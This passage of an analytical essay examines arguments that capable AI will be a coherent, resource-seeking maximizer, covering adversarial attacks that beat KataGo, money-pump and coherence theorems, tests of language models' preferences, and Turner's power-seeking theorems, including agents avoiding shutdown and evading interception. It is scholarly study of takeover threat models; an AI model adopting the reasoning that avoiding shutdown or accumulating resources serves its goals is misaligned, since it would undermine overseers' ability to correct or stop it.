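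In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested why the network misjudges some groups. It probably judges whether a group is safe by passing simple counts from stone to stone. This method works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to teach the network a more accurate one. He attributed this to the combination of a convolutional network and a shortage of examples. The vision transformer's losses count against the convolutional network as a cause, but not against the shortage of examples.

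The KataGo results show that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that people can predict, even in a game with fixed rules where it had enormous practice. Defenders of efficiency can fairly object that KataGo is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, because it can't read a paper about its weakness or update its network during a game. An agent that could do both might stop falling for the ring after one loss.

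These networks are two to four years old. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Press accounts describe him winning through territorial play and one well-judged fight, with no mention of a ring. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

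The result concerns the size of the gap between people and AI. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that many experts would have counted a single win as a success and some analysts thought a person might need six stones. Shin wasn't confident he could win consistently with two. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. Levels on the ladder are relative to people at a particular time, and people can improve by studying the machine.

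Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. If he is right, this is another predictable mistake, because a losing player should prefer a risky plan that might work to a safe plan that loses. Three games are too few to establish that KataGo plays this way.

### Uneven ability in current systems

Language models' skill varies a great deal from task to task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarizes their ability at software and research tasks with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and about an hour and a half for 80% (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). Across recent models, the 80% horizon is a quarter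 to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, and the ratio between them hasn't been shrinking as models improve.

A model with these horizons completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours and fails one in five of those that take 90 minutes. Making the tasks eight times shorter therefore improves its odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the odds kept improving at that rate, they would be 16:1 for tasks of about 11 minutes, and the model would still fail about one in 17. This extrapolation is only illustrative, but it shows how slowly reliability can improve as tasks get shorter.

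Part of the gap may come from the measurements. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people probably push the 80% horizons down and, for the most capable models, the 50% horizons up. One correction would lower the 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce a 12-hour horizon to 8.4 hours, still more than five times the 80% horizon. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

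The gap shows that a model's success depends on much more than task length, but it doesn't show that people can predict which tasks the model will fail. To test efficiency directly, researchers could ask programmers to name the failures in advance and describe a better approach, then check whether they were right. But if a model fails a 90-minute task that a skilled programmer would normally finish, the programmer had the better strategy, so the model was not instrumentally efficient relative to that person on that task. Calling the model "human-level" would also be misleading, because it suggests that its strengths and weaknesses are distributed like a person's.

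In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) go further and reject general ability as a goal. They argue that people only seem general because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates on fewer tasks, and that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry.

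Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with what they do have.

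Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about generality, an agent could still be efficient relative to people. It only has to match people on the problems that people can think about, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a narrow range. It also doesn't have to be a single network, because they allow for systems that combine specialists, and a limit argument can treat such a system as one agent. Their case is a reason not to assume that skill in one domain carries over to the rest, so someone who observes superhuman mathematics still has to give a reason to expect superhuman planning or knowledge of people.

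One proposal is to measure an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, with the goal of building a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do. Such a system could become superhuman at everything while being worse than people at whatever it had just started to learn. An argument that needs the agent to be efficient on its first attempt therefore assumes more than one that allows it time to practice. Even after KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, its December 2023 network lost 65% of its games to a new version of the attack that uses them.

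## Does more intelligence make an agent a consistent maximizer?

A limit argument starts from an agent with a goal, and it needs the chess robot's kind of goal, not the horse's. Someone who reasons from capability alone can't simply assume that kind, but there is a well-known derivation of it that doesn't depend on what the agent wants:

1. An agent that does not choose as if it were maximizing expected utility will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return.
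2. A sufficiently capable agent will not do that.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.

This is the coherence argument. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent in a way that lets them all be described as maximizing one utility function. The agent doesn't need to contain such a function or calculate with it. The waste in the first step is called a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none.

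### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for a cent, then A for another cent, then C for a third. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with C again and 3 cents less. After 100 rounds it has lost $3. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

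In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson illustrates a money pump with a dean who uses three contracts to exploit a professor. He requires that the agent know in advance what offers it will get, since otherwise the loss might only reflect ignorance.

Omohundro's version needs no trader. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. So the cent in the first example can stand for any resource an agent uses up by going in circles.

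The agent has to drop at least one of its three preferences to stop the losses, but it doesn't matter which. There are six ways to rank three options, and all of them are safe from the pump. The argument therefore doesn't show which goals a capable agent will have, only that they must be consistent with each other.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to quantities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. If she had valued oranges at one fixed rate and refused every trade that was bad at that rate, she couldn't have ended up with less of one fruit and no more of the other.

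Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. In his example, a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If the hospital could use ten more machines, the administrator would save 30 people by buying them instead of the liver. An administrator who has made every such improvement behaves as if a life had a constant price, even if he hates the idea of pricing lives. Yudkowsky notes that this describes the administrator's spending, not his thoughts, and that logic alone can't show he should want to save the most lives.

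### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among gambles and certain outcomes are consistent with maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
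- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% brings the same thing, Z, in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.

People often violate independence. In an experiment that Yudkowsky adapts from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that U($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × U($5 million). The second implies that 0.45 × U($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × U($1 million), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5 million) greater than U($1 million),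 which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A switch is set to A, the certain million, but can be moved to B, the 90% chance of 5 million. A coin flip will decide whether you play. Before the flip you face the second pair of gambles, so you pay a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lets you play, you face the first pair, so you pay another cent to move it back. You have paid two cents to leave the switch where it was. If you had foreseen the second payment, you would not have made the first, so this pump works only on people who don't plan ahead.

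Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not proofs. For the real argument, he cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. Roughly, no other policy dominates yours if and only if yours maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances.

He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful machine will still look coherent to people if it wastes resources only in ways they can't notice. This applies the previous section's notion of efficiency to preferences. It also makes the conclusion more modest, because people can then treat the machine as a maximizer only as far as they can tell.

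### Agents that can't compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step of the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems people cite and finds none showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

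Thornley argues that completeness isn't trivial, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something, because the agent can lack a preference in two different ways. One is indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer that one. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help you decide. An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness.

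A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose an agent has the egg and $100, and has a gap between the album and the egg with either $100 or $99. The trader offers the album for the egg and $100, then offers the egg and $99 for the album. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, and the trader can start over.

Thornley proposes a rule that stops this, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and $100 will refuse the egg and $99 and keep the album. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, because the agent never preferred the egg and $99 to the album. But no utility function describes this agent, because the album would need to have the same utility as both the egg with $100 and the egg with $99.

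The proof that the rule always works assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it takes its own later choices into account when it makes earlier ones. Thornley argues that if an agent lacks the knowledge or the foresight, its losses don't show that its preferences are defective. We would also expect a very capable agent to have both, at least when its surroundings are simple enough.

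He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that let people shut them down.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two goods will let him swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle. This exploits an agent that forgets what it gave up, but not one that follows Thornley's rule. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that is neither a maximizer nor dominated. He compared Thornley's case to a rock, to which the theorem doesn't apply because a rock has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. He repeated that his agent could be as powerful as anyone liked,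 as long as its preferences had a gap.

Other readers raised a stronger objection, which is that an agent following the rule looks from the outside as if it has settled on a price. In the example, it gave up the egg and $100 for the album and then refused the egg and $99, just as someone would who thought the album was worth the egg and $100. Each choice settles another price, and after enough choices it may be impossible to tell the agent from a maximizer.

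But the prices depend on the order of the offers. If the agent had started with the egg and $150, it might have given that up for the album too, and the album would seem to be worth $50 more. A utility function could summarize the agent's choices afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict them. People are supposed to be able to use limit arguments to predict what an agent will do, so this matters even if the agent eventually looks like a consistent maximizer.

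### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted Thornley's point about completeness but thought his title was misleading. Shah proved a small theorem: an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires more than the absence of cycles. Shah thought people arguing for AI risk can't rely on coherence alone. They also have to show that AI systems will be goal-directed, and he thought there were plausible arguments for that.

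His reason for doubting that coherence is enough comes from an earlier essay. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. For example, Dennett's lectern becomes a perfect maximizer if we assign utility 1 to the history in which it stays put and 0 to every other history of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence.

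The money pump has the same problem. Perhaps the agent that lost $3 enjoys trading in circles and thinks 3 cents a round is a fair price, just as people pay to ride a carousel. To call the $3 a waste, we have to assume that the agent cares only about what it has at the end.

The reply accepts that Shah's argument is sound but finds that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Shah later conceded part of the point, agreeing that calling an agent a maximizer does rule some things out if we know what it would do in every situation, not only what it has done. He still maintained that coherence implies nothing about AI risk unless we add assumptions about the world or about the kinds of utility function an AI would have.

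A defender can add the assumption that the agent cares about results. Companies train AI systems to produce results, such as working software, so the systems may well come to care about them. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on how companies train these systems, and the original derivation was supposed to depend only on capability.

### How strong the pressure is

The philosopher Adam Bales makes a related objection in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility. One simple reason is that an inconsistency does no harm until circumstances expose it. Many people have the preferences that Allais described, but few lose money because of them, since nobody offers them the series of trades that would exploit those preferences. As with the small biases in the previous section, a sensible agent would leave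 an inconsistency alone if it cost 3 cents a year and fixing it would take $5 worth of effort.

Philosophers who defend money pumps usually say it doesn't matter whether anyone would actually exploit the agent, because the loss is only a symptom of a conflict in the agent's own judgments. The philosopher David Lewis remarked about the similar Dutch book argument for consistent betting that there aren't many sneaky Dutchmen around. The conflict may be a good reason to think that an agent *ought* to be coherent. But as Thornley observes, writers on AI safety conclude that advanced agents *will* be coherent, and that depends on how often the losses occur and how large they are.

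Grace (2021) responds to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by defending a weaker version of the argument. An agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to remove the inconsistencies that cause the losses. Coherence arguments therefore describe a pressure on agents, even if they don't guarantee the outcome. This seems right, and it fits the repair example, in which the pressure is real but small. It is also a much weaker claim than that any sufficiently capable agent is a maximizer.

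Grace has also argued that an agent can tend toward an outcome without pursuing it as far as possible. Someone who likes a tidy house makes it tidier most days, but doesn't spend her savings on cleaners or ban visitors. A utility function that gave a small weight to tidiness and separate weights to everything else she cares about could describe her. But if we knew only that she tends to make the house tidier, we would be wrong to infer that she bans visitors.

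The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether great capability has to belong to an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world in which AI systems supply services, such as translating a document or designing a part, and people combine these services as needed. Each service could be far better than any human at its task and stop when the task is done. Together, the services could do nearly everything a superintelligence could do, although no single utility function would guide them.

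Before Drexler's report, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied to proposals of this kind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that competition favors systems that act for themselves. If a trading program needs a person to approve each of 1,000 decisions a day, at a minute each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A rival that drops the approvals will be faster and cheaper. Gwern also argued that systems that can choose their own actions learn better, because they can decide what to look at and which experiments to try.

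Gwern's argument is independent of money pumps and gives a better reason than they do to expect capable AI systems to be agents, though it doesn't show that these systems will be maximizers. A business gains from a program that completes long tasks without supervision, but it gains little or nothing more if the program also pursues a single goal across all its tasks.

### Tests of language models' preferences

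Researchers can now check whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to average out chance and position effects.

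They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the language model picks x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

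Larger models had more coherent preferences. The researchers measured how often three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. Random preferences would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results, as expected utility requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

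This is the best evidence that coherence increases with capability, but the arguments above imply two limits. First, the model had to answer "A" or "B", so the experiment couldn't reveal a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign that preferences were becoming complete, but Thornley's agent would also have to pick a letter. Second, the cycles are rare only after averaging. In the 76% case, about one answer in four still goes the other way, and a trader who deals with the model once gets a single answer, not the average.

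*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of forced choice using the countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used to calculate how a model trades off lives in different places. Models appeared to value countries unequally when they had to state a preference, but the results changed when they could give a neutral answer. The paper concluded that the way the questions are asked creates much of what such tests measure. Earlier questionnaires had similar problems. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the language of a prompt or the order of the questions significantly shifted models' answers to questionnaires, and that researchers adopted forced choices partly for that reason.

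Later studies have looked at what models do as well as what they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first measured each model's ranking of outcomes and found it coherent. It then gave the model tasks with a consequence that the model ranked either high or low, and had other models judge the work without knowing the consequence. The work was no better when the model ranked the consequence highly, whereas a person who badly wanted an outcome would normally try harder to get it. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality of the work.

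*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices between real tasks instead of described outcomes. It reports that a parallel study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared models' actual choices with their stated preferences and found only moderate coherence. It also cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models state nearly identical values but often behave quite differently from those values. Mazeika and colleagues' result about stated preferences may well hold up, but it doesn't tell us much about whether models act on those preferences, and the coherence argument is about actions.

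### Whether errors become more random

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed the opposite trend in a 2023 essay. His "hot mess" theory holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. He had one group of people rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This may reflect how people judge others more than it reflects intelligence, because we know a lot about a famous person's conflicting aims and very little about an animal's.

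Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure this in AI systems. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times in most cases, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, and one that failed in a different way each time would have high variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

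The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

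Model size had mixed effects. Variance made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' error on easy questions and the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that in this setting they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

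Averaging several attempts reduces the randomness. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. An agent that checks its plans before acting might still get some of the benefit.

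Suppose a small model's estimates average 3 units too high, with a variance of 1. Its mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, and variance accounts for 10% of it. A larger model's estimates average 0.5 units too high, with a variance of 0.75. Its mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.75 = 1, and variance accounts for 75% of it. The larger model is therefore far more "incoherent" by this measure, even though its answers are more accurate and vary less.

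*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical meaning and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested, so they can't support a conclusion about those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is friendlier, and argues that the measure lumps together kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

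Hägele and colleagues state some limits of their study. Bias is defined only relative to a correct answer, so they mostly used tasks that have one, where the people training a model can say exactly what they want. They expect that if people train a model toward the wrong objective, the resulting error will dominate as other kinds of error shrink. They offer no tested explanation for why longer reasoning brings more randomness. On the open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the text of the answers varied, so a model that gave the same refusal in different words would also show some variance.

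Their paper nevertheless concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. This is also a prediction about very capable systems, extrapolated from a trend in models released in 2025. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, and a more capable system finds more questions easy. If a future system treats today's hardest tasks the way present models treat easy ones, the same data suggest that its remaining errors on those tasks would be more systematic. The prediction therefore depends on people continuing to give such systems tasks at the edge of their ability.

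## From having goals to acquiring resources

Even if a capable agent does maximize expected utility, despite the doubts in the last section, we can't yet tell what it will do. It could coherently pursue paperclips, tidy houses or staying in one place. To predict that it will acquire resources, we need a reason why agents with very different goals would all find resources useful and try to get them. Arguments for this usually start from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

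### Bostrom's five means

The thesis infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, because those means help with a wide range of final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people's ability to override AI systems, lists the five means he named:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are
- cognitive enhancement
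- technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn resources into results
- resource acquisition

The case for each of them rests mostly on examples. In their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that a system built to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. They add that these assets help less with some goals, such as doing nothing, which is why the thesis covers a wide range of goals rather than all of them.

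Some of the five could hold without the others. The survey cites Salib's objection to self-improvement, which is that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so has a reason not to build one. If he is right, cognitive enhancement can conflict with goal-content integrity.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the inference that many agents will pursue something because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the law. The inference is safest for an agent that cares about only one goal.

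### A choice between one ending and three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known formal result on the subject. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a reward for each state, and moves that lead from one state to another. Where a move leads depends only on the current state and the move. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible.

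Suppose an agent has two moves. One leads to an end state, where the agent stays for good. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can go to any of three other end states. The hub itself gives no reward. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the rewards of the four end states independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have it, and three of them lie behind the hub, so the agent picks the hub 75% of the time. If the fourth end state represents being switched off, three out of four such agents avoid it, although none of them cares about survival for its own sake.

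The argument doesn't need uniform rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the single end state gets the 0.9 in 6 of them. In any of these 6 arrangements, swapping the 0.9 with the reward of a state behind the hub makes the agent prefer the hub. Turner and colleagues use swaps of this kind to prove that the side with more options is optimal in at least as many arrangements as the other side. In this example, it is optimal in 18 of the 24.

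They also define the power of a state, as an average over the reward functions the agent might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the most total reward an agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward of s, and the formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't influence it. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for each move the agent has to wait, and the fraction in front turns a total into an amount per move. In the example, the single end state has a power of 0.5 and the hub has 0.75, because the highest of three uniform draws averages 0.75. Power in this sense means being in a good position to pursue goals, which doesn't have to involve power over anybody.

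Now charge the agent 0.2 for reaching the hub. If the single end state pays x, the hub is worth it only when at least one of the three other rewards is above x + 0.2, which has probability 1 − (x + 0.2)³. When x is above 0.8, the hub can't be worth it at all. Averaging over x gives about 55%. For any charge c between 0 and 1, the probability is:

P(hub) = 0.75 − c + c⁴/4

A penalty of about 0.25 lowers the figure to 50%, so a small penalty can remove most of the tendency. The proof by swapping also no longer works, because the two sides now differ in more than their number of options.

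Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding end states. From these they conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Some of the behavior in their proven results is harmless or even welcome. For example, a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it closes off options.

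### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real agents aren't optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A way of making decisions is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever its settings lead it to A, rearranging those settings leads it to B. The settings might be a utility function, or the rewards that developers use in training. If n different rearrangements do this, and no two ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The swaps in the hub example are a case with n = 3.

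Turner and Tadepalli's simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes, in which a ghost kills the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An optimal agent survives in four of the six cases, as does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. A noisy agent, which usually picks the best outcome, survives more than 99% of the time in four cases and less than 1% of the time in the other two. An agent that chooses at random among all outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two cases and half the time in the other four. They prove the same kind of tendency for agents that choose at random from their top few options.

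This is a considerable improvement for bounded agents, because none of them has to reason perfectly. Developers also want retargetability, since a training method is useful if it can produce an agent for whatever task they have in mind.

The result still requires an algorithm capable enough to find and reach the options. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure, the learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room. No choice of rewards could steer it out, so the result doesn't apply to it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can be steered by rewards. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword elsewhere, the agent stays, and if we swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve.

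The conclusion of the counting argument also depends on whether the agent chooses between actions or final outcomes. Suppose it has five buttons and will die unless it presses "down". An agent that picks a button for its immediate reward will usually press one of the other four and die. An agent that picks a final outcome will usually press "down", because most outcomes require it to be alive. A bounded agent that plans only a little way ahead may be more like the first agent.

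### Turner's own reservations

Turner has repeatedly warned against reading too much into his results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened a claim about an early version of them because one link between power and convergence was "a bit tautological", since both sides depended on the same variable.

Turner and colleagues note that the results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover only optimal policies in finite decision processes, and that even superhuman policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. The results also count reward functions without measuring how likely each one is to be used. Developers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random, though Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They add that they don't yet formally understand when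 policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

Turner's later criticism is more basic. He came to think that optimal policies are a misleading way to approach alignment, and he regretted dismissing someone who had told him so early on. Part of the reason, which he and Tadepalli mention in a footnote, is that reward in training is a signal for adjusting a network. It doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. So even if most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that trained systems will avoid it. Turner still thinks the theorems show something interesting about systems that plan with their own utility function.

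### What the conclusion takes for granted

The hub represents a stock of resources. The prediction that a capable agent will go there and keep returning for more depends on six premises that people seldom state.

The argument applies only if the agent keeps wanting more. Suppose the agent is content with any reward of at least 0.5 and takes the single end state whenever that is good enough. It then goes to the hub only about 48% of the time, or about 20% if it is content with 0.2. Turner and Tadepalli's satisfied agents still favor the larger side, but only because they choose at random among all acceptable outcomes. Agents that are equally easy to satisfy can therefore behave very differently, depending on how they choose. Defenders answer that an agent with a modest goal may still never be satisfied if it maximizes the *probability* of achieving that goal, since an agent that has to deliver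 one cup of coffee can always make delivery slightly more certain. This is true of an ideal maximizer, but each gain is smaller than the last, so a small penalty for continuing is enough to stop it.

The agent must also care about the distant future. If the end states behind the hub are one move further away, the agent picks the hub with probability 0.75 × γ, which is 67.5% for γ = 0.9 and 37.5% for γ = 0.5. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to choose the larger or the smaller side, because it compares only the next two states. A long future also makes a one-time charge matter less. If an agent collects its reward on ten successive moves but incurs the charge of 0.2 only once, the charge averages 0.02 per move and the agent picks the hub 73% of the time. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future ignores any one-time charge, however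 large. Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents of this kind.

The step from having goals to acquiring resources assumes that nothing in the agent forbids the means. The hub example leaves out rules such as "don't take what isn't yours" because it assigns rewards only to end states. If an agent has a strict rule against entering the hub, the probability that it goes there is zero, whatever lies beyond it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that such aversions make it impossible to be certain that an agent will seek power. He adds that if we know nothing about its preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so a tendency to seek power could survive. However, developers do know something about an agent's preferences, because they try to train such aversions in. Whether the training works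 is an empirical question that the theorems don't help to answer.

An agent has reason to acquire resources only if it gains more from them than it gives up to get them. Adding options can't always make up for a large penalty. With 99 end states behind the hub and no penalty for going there, the agent goes there 99% of the time. With a penalty of 0.2, it goes there about 79% of the time. No number of options can raise that above 80%, because the agent always chooses the single end state outside the hub when that state is worth more than 0.8. This limit exists because rewards in the example stop at 1. There may be no limit for an agent whose utility keeps growing with resources.

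The argument also assumes that others can't stop the agent. Suppose people intercept the agent on the way to the hub with probability q, and it then gets nothing. It will try with probability 0.75 × (1 − q), so a one-in-three chance of interception lowers that probability from 75% to 50%. This is why the chess robot in the first section left its off-switch alone. A stronger agent faces a smaller q, so this premise depends on capability more directly than the other premises do, though what matters is the agent's capability relative to whoever might oppose it.

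Finally, the agent must have a move available that gets it the resources. A translation service that can only return translated text may have no way to reach the hub, whatever it would do with the resources. Designers can restrict moves, and an agent can also fail to discover moves that exist, as DQN did. Defenders reply that more capable agents find moves their designers never listed. That is plausible when the environment contains such moves, but anyone making the argument has to say what they are.

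### Power without knowledge of the goals

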